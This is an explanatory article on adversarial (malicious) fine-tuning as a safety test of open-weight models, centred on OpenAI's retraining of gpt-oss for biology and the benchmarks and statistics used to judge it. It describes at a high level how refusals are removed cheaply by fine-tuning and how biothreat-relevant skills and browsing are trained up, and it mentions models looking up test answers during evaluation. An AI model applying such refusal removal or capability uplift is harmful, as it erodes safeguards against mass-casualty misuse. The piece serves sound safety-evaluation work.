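# Adversarial fine-tuning as a test of the biological capability ceiling of open-weight AI models

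## Why developers fine-tune their own open models for harm

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight AI model. In adversarial fine-tuning, a safety test for such models, the developer or an outside research group retrains the model as a malicious user might, then measures how capable it has become in a dangerous field. The retraining usually has two parts. One gets the model to answer requests that its developer taught it to refuse, and the other raises its skill in the field. OpenAI researchers named the practice malicious fine-tuning (MFT) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They applied it to gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models that the company released in August 2025, and covered biology and cybersecurity. Biology is the more worrying of the two for these models because OpenAI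 found gpt-oss most capable there.

### Weights, training and refusals

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to predict the next fragment of text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 61 gigabytes and runs on a single data-centre chip. Copying such a model is no harder than copying a long film. Most leading developers keep the weights of their best systems private, but Meta, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among those that have published some, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted in its report on open models.

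Training sets a model's weights in stages. During pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text (trillions of fragments, for gpt-oss), and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to give the actual next fragment a higher probability. The model acquires most of its factual knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from these weights, generally with far less data. The two main kinds are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses sample requests paired with good answers, and adjusts the weights so that the model produces similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, a grader scores them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

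Developers use fine-tuning to make a raw model useful, and they use it to instil refusals. A request for help with a biological weapon then gets an apology in place of an answer. But a refusal governs when the model answers, and the knowledge it would have drawn on is mostly still in the weights. CNAS (2024), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this point about safety fine-tuning in general: it had largely failed to remove the underlying capabilities, and anyone with the weights could reverse it easily and cheaply. (OpenAI also filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss. That is a different sort of protection, because it acts on what the model learns in the first place.)

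A company that runs a model on its own servers has a second line of defence because it can see requests, close accounts, and add filters soon after it discovers a problem. In a comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. It wrote that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without going through OpenAI. In 2020, OpenAI had offered GPT-3 only through a paid interface, partly so that it could adjust access if harmful uses turned up.

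Publishing the weights gives up both defences, and permanently. The developer sees no requests, has no account to close, and cannot recall the copies.

### The 2023 exercise with Llama 2

A group around Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made an early attempt to find out what this means for biology. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each played a would-be bioterrorist who was open about this aim, and tried to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The researchers picked that virus because immunity to its modern descendants makes a new pandemic from it unlikely.

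Participants typed their questions into two versions of Llama-2-70B, at the time the largest language model with public weights. One was Meta's version, which refused almost every openly malicious request. Outside developers had retrained the other to remove its refusals, and the researchers then trained it further on published virology papers. This altered version nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics, and all but one participant found it much more helpful than Meta's.

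No participant gathered enough information to obtain the virus in the one to three hours allowed, although one came very close. The researchers could get the altered model to lead them along the most accessible route in half an hour, but only by recognising and ignoring its false statements. The novices lacked that skill and lost a good deal of time to invented facts and references.

The study's design has a serious gap because no group worked with the internet alone. Participants used both models side by side and could search the web throughout, so the exercise cannot show how much of anyone's progress came from the models. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection, saying they did not claim the information was unobtainable elsewhere, only that a model makes it quicker and easier to assess what is feasible. That may well be true, but testing it would also require a comparison group.

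Its cost figures are more reliable and directly relevant to adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers estimated that renting the computing power to train Llama-2-70B from scratch would have cost an individual roughly $3–6 million. Removing the refusals cost $200, less than a ten-thousandth of that. The extra virology training cost about $20 and did not appreciably improve accuracy or capability. On this evidence, removing refusals, the first part of an attacker's work, was already trivial in 2023. The second part is making a model better at biology than its developer left it, and the project tried only one inexpensive method, which failed.

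### The trouble with testing the released version

In its March 2024 comment to NTIA, OpenAI wrote that rigorous safety testing of an open release should cover a reasonable range of the ways a malicious actor could realistically modify the model, including fine-tuning. It quoted this passage seventeen months later in the gpt-oss model card. OpenAI seemed to see less urgency in 2024, when it said that the weaker protection of open models had limited consequences because it did not consider even its most capable models especially risky.

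Developers of open models tended to report how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 as recent examples. The refusal rate is useful to someone who deploys the model unmodified, but it is poor evidence of what a determined attacker could do, because the attacker would use a modified version.

Refusals can make a test score badly understate a model's capability, as one result for gpt-oss shows. Gryphon Free Response is a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score roughly 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the experts.

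Most of the other biology tests in the study look harmless, so the released model answers them and its score is informative. But that score measures the model as OpenAI released it, not how much better it could get with training on the right material or with better tools.

### The capability ceiling

What a developer would like to know before publishing is the best performance that any attacker within a stated budget could get out of the model. This is the capability ceiling, and a little notation makes it easier to see what a test can establish about it. Let M be the model and B the attacker's budget, counted in expertise and data as well as money. Let A(B) be the set of all adaptations that B can pay for: every way of retraining the model, every tool, every style of prompting, any amount of extra computation at the time of answering. Let S be the score on some chosen measure of dangerous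 skill. Then

C*(M,B) = the maximum of S(a(M)) over all adaptations a in A(B).

The ceiling never falls as B grows, because a richer attacker can still do everything that a poorer one can. B also needs an upper limit for the ceiling to mean much, because an attacker who could afford to train an equally good model from scratch would not need M. Wallace and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who cannot afford that, but who has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing.

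No developer can try every adaptation in A(B), so developers test a handful of them and report the best score. Apart from random measurement error, that score cannot exceed the ceiling C*, so it is only a lower bound. To claim that a model is safe, a developer needs an upper bound showing that C* lies below some danger threshold, whatever the attacker does.

If the threshold is 50 points and the best retrained version scores 55, the ceiling is above the threshold. If that version scores 42, the ceiling is at least 42, but it might be 43, or it might be 70 and need a method that the testers did not think of. The $20 of virology training in the Llama 2 exercise failed, for example, but that was one inexpensive method, and a careful team with a thousand times the money might have achieved more.

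To get from the lower bound to a claim of safety, a developer must argue that its own search was at least as good as any real attacker's would be. The natural way to support that argument is to make the simulated attacker stronger than the likely ones, as OpenAI did by using its best internal training methods on gpt-oss. The model card describes the test as designed to reach the model's "upper-bound capabilities". This is a fair statement of intent, but it overstates what the test delivers. In the research paper, OpenAI acknowledges that it "might undershoot maximum capability elicitation", meaning that its methods might not draw the best possible performance out of the model.

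Another difficulty is that developers run the test once, before release, but the weights stay available permanently and people keep finding ways to improve existing models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), a long-standing critic of AI development, told NTIA that nobody had a reliable method for ruling out capabilities even after training, and that new prompting techniques, fine-tuning and supporting software had improved models' abilities in ways that were hard to predict. If so, A(B) keeps growing after release, and a ceiling that was safely under the threshold in 2025 may not stay there, even for an attacker with the same budget.

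### OpenAI's threshold and its two questions

The threshold for gpt-oss came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling capabilities that could lead to severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two levels, High and Critical, for each of the three fields it tracks: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself.

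In biology and chemistry a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Each part of this definition matters:

- A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. The definition does not concern the complete layman, nor the specialist.
- The threats are known ones. Help for an expert who wants to develop a new and highly dangerous agent falls under Critical.
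- Counterfactual means that the help must go beyond what the novice could have managed anyway, and the framework fixes the comparison at unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

Because the date in the last item sets the baseline before today's chatbots, a model can count as High even if several rival models already offer the same help. The level therefore measures absolute risk, meaning the danger a model poses regardless of what else is available.

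The framework requires a model rated High to have safeguards against misuse before people outside OpenAI can use it. OpenAI can supply these for a hosted product, and in July 2025 it released ChatGPT Agent while treating it as High in biology. Refusals and monitoring could hardly meet the same requirement for an open-weight model, for the reasons given above, so a High rating would have been a strong reason to keep the gpt-oss weights private. These rules date from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising them, so later models may have to meet a different standard.

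OpenAI first tested the larger gpt-oss model before adversarial fine-tuning and found it below the company's indicative thresholds for High in all three fields. It then asked whether adversaries could fine-tune the model to reach High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. The second question concerns marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. The two questions can have different answers, because a model below High could still be far more capable than any other open model, and one that reaches High could add little risk if other open models had already reached that level.

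OpenAI's answer to both was no. The first judgement came from its Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that oversees the framework and makes recommendations to OpenAI's management. Wallace and colleagues expressly left the final determination of risk to others. Their narrower task was to find out how gpt-oss compares with existing models, how far stronger elicitation could raise its scores, and how easily someone else could do the same once the weights were released. These questions concern test scores, but OpenAI defines High by what a novice could actually make with the model's help, so the advisory group had to judge how much it could infer about that from the scores.

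## How gpt-oss was trained to simulate a capable attacker

The scores that OpenAI's advisory group had to interpret depend on who is assumed to be retraining the model. A hobbyist with a few hundred dollars can remove a model's refusals, as the Llama 2 exercise showed, but is unlikely to improve its biological capability much. A government laboratory could improve it far more, but might not need someone else's model. OpenAI simulated an attacker between these two, much closer to the government laboratory.

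### The assumed attacker

Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, a good knowledge of machine learning, and the hardware and software to run reinforcement learning on a very large model. This attacker can collect training data on the harmful subject and spend seven figures in dollars on computing time. It lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so it has to start from one that someone else has released.

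This attacker is a team of AI engineers, even though the High threshold concerns novices in biology, because the person who retrains a model may not be the person who uses it. Wallace and colleagues note that many open models already have "uncensored" versions that anyone can download. A novice could get an expertly retrained biology model in the same way, so the threshold has to apply to the best model that any skilled person might make available to novices. That person may not intend harm, since training a model for ordinary scientific work can also increase its dangerous abilities.

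OpenAI gave its simulated attacker its most effective reinforcement-learning methods. Few outsiders have anything comparable, so in this respect the test is more demanding than the written description of the attacker requires. It is unclear whether OpenAI also spent anything close to the budget it attributed to the attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention seven figures as an example but do not report what their own run cost, and OpenAI listed cost estimates in the model card as a matter for follow-up.

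### Could the attacker train its own model?

A lot depends on the assumption that this attacker could not build an equivalent of gpt-oss, and some arithmetic helps to test it. According to OpenAI, the training run for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models, took 2.1 million hours on the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. A thousand of these chips working day and night would need about three months. Rental prices vary, but suppose that an hour on one chip costs between $2 and $3. Then the run costs

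2.1 million hours × $2 = $4.2 million, or

2.1 million hours × $3 = $6.3 million.

Both sums are close to the $3–6 million that Gopal and colleagues estimated for Llama-2-70B in 2023. An attacker with just under $10 million, the top of the assumed range, could pay for the whole run at up to about $4.70 an hour. An attacker with $1 million could buy only 330,000 to 500,000 hours, or 16–24% of the original run. The smaller gpt-oss model needed a little over a tenth of the computing, so a run of that size would cost around half a million dollars at these prices.

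The price of chips alone does not rule out training from scratch, but the other requirements are a bigger obstacle. The 2.1 million chip-hours cover one successful run by a company with optimised software and experience of training many models. A new team would also have to pay for failed runs and preliminary experiments, and it would probably get less out of each hour. It would need trillions of tokens of cleaned text. OpenAI gives the figure in its account of pre-training and does not make clear whether it includes the later reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason and use tools. For that stage, the company used techniques similar to those behind o3, a closed model released in April 2025, and it has not published the details.

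The assumption looks reasonable, but it rests far more on expertise, data and failed runs than on computing power. It also covers a rather narrow group of attackers, those who can run advanced reinforcement learning on a 117-billion-parameter model but could not pre-train one. That group will shrink if computing gets cheaper or training more efficient, because more of its members will be able to pre-train their own models instead of using gpt-oss.

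Someone who could pay for most of the original training run could also pay for much more than light retraining, including a long additional stage of pre-training, which OpenAI did not attempt.

### Removing the refusals

OpenAI tested its method on o4-mini, another of its closed models, before finalizing the experiments on gpt-oss, according to METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and was one of three outside reviewers of the work. For gpt-oss, the company started from a near-final checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved shortly before training ended. The checkpoint had similar capabilities to the released model, but because the two were not identical, scores in the research paper and the model card are not exactly comparable.

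Both parts of malicious fine-tuning used reinforcement learning, which is simple to write down. Let D be the set of tasks and R(x, y) the grader's score for the model's answer y to task x. Training adjusts the weights θ to increase

J(θ) = the average of R(x, y) over tasks x drawn from D and answers y that the model writes with weights θ.

Training a model to stop refusing differs from training it to be better at biology mainly in the training data D and the reward R. For anti-refusal training, D contains unsafe requests, and R gives a high score to answers that comply with them. The model can score highly without learning any new biology.

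Wallace and colleagues reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0% with mild tuning of the training settings. They report that the model kept its general ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. This check is important because careless retraining can make a model less competent, which could have made its scores on the dangerous-capability tests misleadingly low.

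This training built on existing methods. Earlier researchers had removed safeguards from open models with supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI had already used reinforcement learning to make helpful-only copies of its closed models, including ChatGPT Agent.

OpenAI ran the biology tests on both the fully retrained gpt-oss and a version that had received only the anti-refusal training. Comparing their scores makes it possible to separate points gained because the model stopped refusing from points gained in other ways.

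OpenAI trained the biology model from a checkpoint that still refused harmful requests, rather than from this version. It mixed the anti-refusal data with the biological material, so the model learned to comply and to answer better in the same run.

### Why OpenAI chose reinforcement learning

OpenAI's o-series models, such as o3 and o4-mini, are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI trains them with large-scale reinforcement learning on those chains of thought, and it had trained gpt-oss in a similar way (OpenAI, 2025). Using the same methods to train gpt-oss further was therefore the obvious choice. In the model card, OpenAI says that its reinforcement learning system adds new capabilities while preserving the way a model reasons.

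Supervised fine-tuning would have needed many example answers for the model to copy. In specialist biology, that means paying experts to write them or taking them from another AI model, whose style of reasoning may not suit the model being trained. Reinforcement learning needs only questions and a reliable way to grade the answers. It also suits a model that uses tools, because the grader can score just the final answer while the model learns which searches lead to it.

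The experimental support for choosing reinforcement learning comes from the cybersecurity half of the study. Wallace and colleagues tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from an internal precursor of o3, and then on the same solutions reworded by gpt-oss. Neither attempt improved the model. They report no such comparison for biology, where a model may gain more from memorising facts than it does in hacking exercises. The choice for biology therefore rests on OpenAI's stated belief that reinforcement learning was the most suitable approach, and on the company's long experience with it.

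Because gpt-oss had been through extensive reinforcement learning before release, the team looked for targeted gains in the dangerous fields and assumed that its general ability would stay about the same. They trained and tested the model at its highest level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long it thinks before answering. In OpenAI's tests without tools, raising this setting from low to high increased the released model's GPQA score from 67.1% to 80.1%.

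### The web browser

A model of this size can reason well but have memorized relatively few facts. On SimpleQA, a set of four thousand short factual questions, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% correctly and 78.2% incorrectly without a browser. OpenAI expected a smaller model to do badly on this test and noted that searching tends to reduce such errors. Much of specialist biology consists of scattered details of this sort, so an attacker would almost certainly let the model search for them.

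OpenAI had also found that browsing substantially raised scores on its biological-risk tests. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT Agent gives some of the clearest evidence of where browsing helps. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend mainly on a thorough search of the literature. The agent answered four correctly, while the earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.

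SecureBio also tested the agent on 15 hard questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, and it did no better than o3. The samples are tiny, SecureBio chose the hard questions because o3 usually got them wrong, and the agent is a different system from gpt-oss. Still, the pattern is plausible, because a browser can find published information but helps less when the answer depends on laboratory experience.

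The released gpt-oss could already run searches and open pages, and the extra training was meant to make it better at this. During the biology run, the model repeatedly reasoned, sent requests to the browser and read the results until it gave an answer. OpenAI trained this sequence end to end, so a good result reinforced the searching as well as the final reasoning.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the browsing tasks it had used to train deep research, a ChatGPT feature that investigates a question across many websites and writes a report. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes tasks ranging from questions with a single correct answer to open-ended assignments with a marking scheme. A second reasoning model marked the responses against the answer or the scheme. The datasets were internal, so an outside attacker would have had to build a substitute.

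### The biological training data

The biology run combined this browsing practice and the anti-refusal data with three kinds of scientific material:

- **Public question sets.** These included the biology portion of GPQA, the biology and chemistry portions of WMDP (multiple-choice questions written to measure knowledge that could help with weapons), and two sets about laboratory work.
- **Internal sets.** Some covered organic chemistry, one covered translation of biological material, and OpenAI had developed another with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, to exercise tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratories rarely write down.
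- **Synthetic protocol errors.** OpenAI produced these specifically for the experiment, to train the model to find mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Wallace and colleagues do not say how large each set was or in what proportions they mixed them. They note in a footnote that building some of the sets probably took more expertise than a novice has, and they think this helps make the result an upper bound on what a novice could gain. This argument works for a novice who has to prepare the data alone, but it is weaker for one who downloads a model someone else has fine-tuned, because the bound then depends on whether any capable group could have assembled better data than OpenAI did.

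Several of the training sets are closely related to the tests. One of the public sets comes from LAB-Bench, which also supplied ProtocolQA, one of OpenAI's main biology tests. Gryphon Scientific helped with both a training set and a test on tacit knowledge. This overlap suits a developer who wants to show that a model stays below a threshold, who should prefer training that raises the test score even if some of the rise is only practice. But a model can improve at a type of question without getting better at the underlying work, so the overlap makes a higher score weaker evidence that the model had become more useful in a laboratory.

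### Protocol debugging

The synthetic errors targeted protocol debugging, which means working out which step in an experiment's written procedure caused the experiment to fail. In their first experiments, Wallace and colleagues found that the model trailed human experts by the widest margin on this task.

METR noted that o3, which OpenAI considered close to High, had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests and fallen short only on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find and correct errors in protocols. If a modest amount of the right training could close that gap, OpenAI would lose one of its best reasons for placing gpt-oss below the High threshold. METR therefore recommended training on material more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the synthetic set.

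The researchers took existing protocols from the internet, had o3 insert errors, and trained gpt-oss to identify them. Because the inserted errors are known, a grader can mark responses during reinforcement learning without a biologist's help. The method also doesn't require o3 to debug as well as experts, since inserting an error is easier than finding one.

The weakness of this training is that errors invented by a language model may be more obvious than the mistakes people make at the bench, or different from them in other ways. A protocol with a planted error also differs from a real failure in which several steps went slightly wrong, or in which the written steps were right but someone carried one out clumsily. So if gpt-oss still fell short of the experts after this training, the reason could be that the skill is hard to teach or that the training examples were poor.

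### Stopping the model from looking up the answers

The tests are meant to measure how well a model can work out answers, but giving the model a browser meant that it could look them up instead. OpenAI calls this contamination and says that it inflates scores. ProtocolQA is especially exposed because its questions come from well-known published protocols with an error added. A model that finds the original can compare the two versions to find the error.

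For this test, OpenAI made a blocklist of websites likely to hold the answers and removed them from the browser's results. An automatic classifier then checked the records of each browsing session for signs of cheating, and staff read every session it flagged. OpenAI used the same checks on a virology test, and reran o3 on ProtocolQA with a blocklist to make the comparison with gpt-oss consistent. Two other biology tests already had some protection because their questions had never appeared online.

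Such precautions can change how a model compares with human experts. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that a helpful-only version of o3 with a browser scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median human expert at 42%. In the ChatGPT Agent system card that July, OpenAI gave a lower figure after further decontamination. The drop may have been only a few points, but it put o3, like every other model tested, below the median expert. METR says that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed the problems and retested all the models.

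It is harder to establish how well the checks worked, because OpenAI did not publish how many biology sessions the classifier flagged or what the reviewers found in them. Wallace and colleagues report seeing no cheating only for the cybersecurity run, in which they also blocked websites with solutions during training. For biology, they describe blocking websites only during testing. If the model could find answers to the public question sets with its browser during training, it may have earned some of its reward that way and learned less biology than it could have from the same amount of training.

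A blocklist also removes access to the published protocol, which a real user could compare with what they did in a failed experiment. Blocking the source gave OpenAI a cleaner measure of the model's own skill, but it may have slightly understated what a person could achieve with the model and an unrestricted browser.

### What OpenAI withheld

Publishing a study like this could help the people it is meant to guard against. Wallace and colleagues described the training only at a high level, and judged that the benefit of being open about the process outweighed the remaining risk. OpenAI did not release the retrained weights, which would have let anyone who obtained them use the model without the skills or budget needed to train it.

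OpenAI gave the outside reviewers an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, methods and test set-up, and held a one-hour question session with the researchers. METR says the material it received included a detailed description of the biology and cybersecurity training tasks, as well as transcripts from tests of the retrained o4-mini. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve what it published.

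The secrecy makes it impossible for anyone outside OpenAI to repeat the experiment exactly. Another laboratory could follow the same general plan on gpt-oss, since the weights are public, but it would have to use its own data and training methods. If it got a higher score, OpenAI would be shown to have missed some of the model's capability. A lower score would be much harder to interpret, because the second team might have been worse at the training.

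## How biological capability was measured

OpenAI tested the retrained gpt-oss on eight sets of biology questions, four of its own and four from SecureBio. In each test, the model reads a question, searches the web if it has a browser, and writes an answer, which a program marks. None of the tests involves a laboratory or a human user.

### OpenAI's own tests

The long-form biothreat questions, known as Gryphon Free Response, come closest to the harm that worries OpenAI. They cover five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific designed the questions and the rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain. Another language model, o1-preview, marks each answer against its rubric. OpenAI compared these marks with a biosecurity expert's judgement and used the comparison to adjust the rubrics and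 the grader.

Experts scored about 20%, a figure Wallace and colleagues call approximate. That is low for specialists, and may be partly due to the marking. Answers that cover more of a rubric's points score higher, and a language model can write at length about all five stages, while a specialist may know one of them well and answer briefly. A model that scores above 20% has therefore not necessarily shown better judgement than the experts.

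The tacit knowledge test is multiple choice and covers the same five stages, focusing on points where a lack of practical know-how would hold someone up. OpenAI and Gryphon made the questions deliberately obscure. To answer some, a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field. For others, only someone who has tried the procedure should know the answer. OpenAI has not published the questions.

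Questions about tacit knowledge should be very hard for a model trained on text. If a model does well, the answers may be easier to infer from published material than the question writers thought, or the wrong options may be too easy to eliminate. Either would make the test a weaker measure of tacit knowledge than its name suggests.

Each ProtocolQA question describes the failed result of a procedure with a planted error and asks how to fix it. FutureHouse, an organisation that develops AI for scientific research, wrote the test in multiple-choice form. OpenAI took 108 of the questions and removed the answer options, so that the model has to find the fault itself. It used GPT-4o to mark the short answers. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took this version, and their median score was 42%.

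OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench after outside reviewers questioned how much it could learn from ProtocolQA. Scientists with PhDs wrote out procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which someone carries out a step badly, for example by breaking up a tissue sample in the wrong way, and the experiment fails. They submitted more than 100 procedures, and OpenAI kept 52 after a quality check. Twelve other experts answered one question per procedure, and OpenAI gave the models the same 52 questions. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4%, the experts' 80th-percentile score.

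TroubleshootingBench also uses subtler protocol errors than ProtocolQA. It is probably the best of the four tests of practical skill, but it is small.

### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio's tests range from textbook methods to knowledge that few people have:

- **Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT):** essential knowledge for working with a set of pathogens that experts selected.
- **Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT):** 200 questions on a broad range of basic laboratory methods.
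- **Virology Capabilities Test (VCT):** questions about what went wrong in virology experiments. The full test has 322 questions, many of them with images. Because gpt-oss cannot process images, Wallace and colleagues used only the 101 questions that do not need them.
- **World-Class Biology (WCB):** 70 open questions on rare knowledge and difficult inferences, with a rubric for marking the answers.

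The HPCT, MBCT and VCT use a multiple-response format, in which a model must select every correct answer, according to SecureBio. This makes guessing much less useful. A random guess is right 25% of the time on an ordinary question with four options, but only about 3% of the time (1 in 32) on a question with five statements that may each be true or false.

Wallace and colleagues give a human score for only one of the four tests, the VCT, where experts average 22%. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, these virologists had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. Each expert answered only part of the full set, which includes questions with images, so the 22% is only roughly comparable with scores on the text-only version.

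The model card reports on a different virology question set from SecureBio, with 350 questions and an average human score of 40%. Wallace and colleagues describe the VCT as an updated version of that set. Experts may therefore score 40% on one version and 22% on the other, so "above expert level" means little unless the reader knows which questions the experts answered and how strictly their answers were marked.

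### Which experts set the standard

The human scores also summarise the experts in different ways. A median is the middle expert's score. About four in five experts score at or below the 80th percentile. A consensus score is what someone would get by answering each question with the experts' most common answer.

Consensus scores tend to be high because individual mistakes cancel out. If three experts answer three questions and each gets a different one wrong, each scores 67%, but the most common answer to every question is right, so the consensus score is 100%. On the tacit knowledge test, the consensus score is 80% and the 80th-percentile expert scores 63%. A model that scored 70% would beat most individual experts but fall short of the consensus.

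OpenAI's two documents give the same expert score for ProtocolQA, 54%, but differ on which of these measures it is. Wallace and colleagues call it the 80th-percentile expert score, while OpenAI calls it the consensus score in the model card. About four of the 19 experts scored at least 54% if it is the 80th percentile, but possibly none did if it is the consensus. The difference matters little for a model below the median of 42%, but it would matter a good deal for one that scored 54%, which could have matched either a good specialist or the combined knowledge of all 19.

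These baselines also come from few people. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile depends mainly on the third- and fourth-best scores, so a different group of 12 could easily have produced a threshold several points higher or lower. OpenAI does not mention in its descriptions of the baselines whether the experts could search the web, as gpt-oss could.

### How much of a score is chance

The questions in a test are a sample of all those that its writers could have asked. A model that would get a third of them right in the long run will do better on some samples and worse on others. If n is the number of questions and p the share answered correctly, an approximate 95% interval is

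p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

On TroubleshootingBench, n is 52, and 36.4% of 52 is about 19 questions. For a model that gets about a third of them right, the interval is

1.96 × √(0.333 × 0.667/52) = 0.128,

or roughly ±13 percentage points. A model with 17 correct answers scores 33% and falls short of the threshold by two questions, but its long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 45%. The test can separate a poor model from an excellent one, but it cannot show that this model is below the threshold.

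ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for a score near one third is about ±9 points. With the MBCT's 200 questions, it would be between ±6 and ±7 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. OpenAI could have gained some precision by giving models all 156 questions in TroubleshootingBench, but questions about the same procedure overlap, and the experts had answered only one in every three.

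Wallace and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the results and measuring how much the score varies between them. For a simple right-or-wrong test, this usually gives intervals close to those from the formula. They acknowledge that some of their intervals are several points wide, which makes it hard to conclude that two models are comparable.

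Two models can be compared more precisely than these intervals suggest if they answered the same questions. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so an unusually difficult set lowers both scores but changes the gap between them much less. That gap comes from the questions that only one model got right.

Suppose model A answers 45 of ProtocolQA's 108 questions correctly and model B answers 36, a gap of 8.3 points. If they had taken separate tests of the same size, the 95% interval for the gap would be about ±13 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Now suppose they took the same test, and both were right on 33 questions and both wrong on 60. Then A alone was right on 12 and B alone on 3. The interval for the gap is

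1.96 × √(12 + 3 − (12 − 3)²/108)/108 = 0.068,

or about ±7 points. The same scores now give reasonable evidence that A is better. This is why overlapping error bars on a chart do not prove that two models are equal. The gain depends on how often the models agree, so a reader needs the results for each question, and a pair of percentages is not enough.

None of these calculations accounts for grading errors. If a grader consistently accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, adding questions only makes the wrong score more precise. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), a study of language models by the US research organisation RAND, Persaud, Lee and colleagues concluded that their automatic grader needed more rigorous study before they could judge its effectiveness. They also found it difficult to design rubrics that deal well with the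 order of steps, which matters because a laboratory procedure can include all the right steps and still fail if they are in the wrong order.

### Which questions still separate models

A long test can be less informative than it looks if every model finds most of it easy. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, measures this by estimating the ability of each candidate together with the properties of each question. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

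P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the candidate's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When the two are equal, the candidate has an even chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability increases past that point. A question on which strong and weak candidates do about equally well has a discrimination near zero.

The information that a question gives about a candidate's ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the candidate answers correctly and a is how sharply the question separates stronger candidates from weaker ones. It is greatest when P is 50%, and only about a thirteenth as much when P is 98%, because nearly everyone of that ability gets the question right. As models improve, a question that was useful for testing them in 2023 can become almost useless by 2026.

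In August 2026, RAND researchers Ellison, Lee and colleagues applied the method to biology in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, which examined what benchmark results show about new AI capabilities. They found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, but some harder tasks still distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

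An overall average can hide gains on the hardest tasks. Suppose every recent model solves the same 90 tasks on a 100-task benchmark, and a new model solves six of the other ten where its predecessor solved two. The total rises only from 92 to 96, even though the new model solves three times as many of the tasks that still distinguish one model from another. For a safety decision, a developer would do better to report results on the hard tasks separately, although the link between those tasks and real risk is so far theoretical.

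A test can also use fewer questions if they are well chosen. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzes 5,255 questions and 192 models on benchmarks for harmful compliance, excessive refusal and truthfulness. Three fixed tests of 25 questions each recovered the abilities that the full benchmarks measured, with less error than random selections of the same size. These were not biology tests, but the approach could help with biology, where expert-written questions are expensive.

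Developers have also started using tests other than question sets. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test of whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another exploratory evaluation, the model carries out a simulated laboratory workflow with harmless organisms. These tasks are closer to research than ProtocolQA is, although 21 results is a very small sample.

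### What a proxy can establish

A proxy benchmark is a harmless test of a skill that developers think a harmful task requires. Most of OpenAI's biology tests are proxy benchmarks. Wallace and colleagues say they measure performance on key bottleneck steps, so the tests cannot show directly whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends treating AI safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports. ProtocolQA measures how often a model can fix one planted error in a written procedure. Concluding from a high score that the model would help a novice also requires assuming that the novice can describe the problem, recognise a good answer, carry it out, and manage everything else the project requires.

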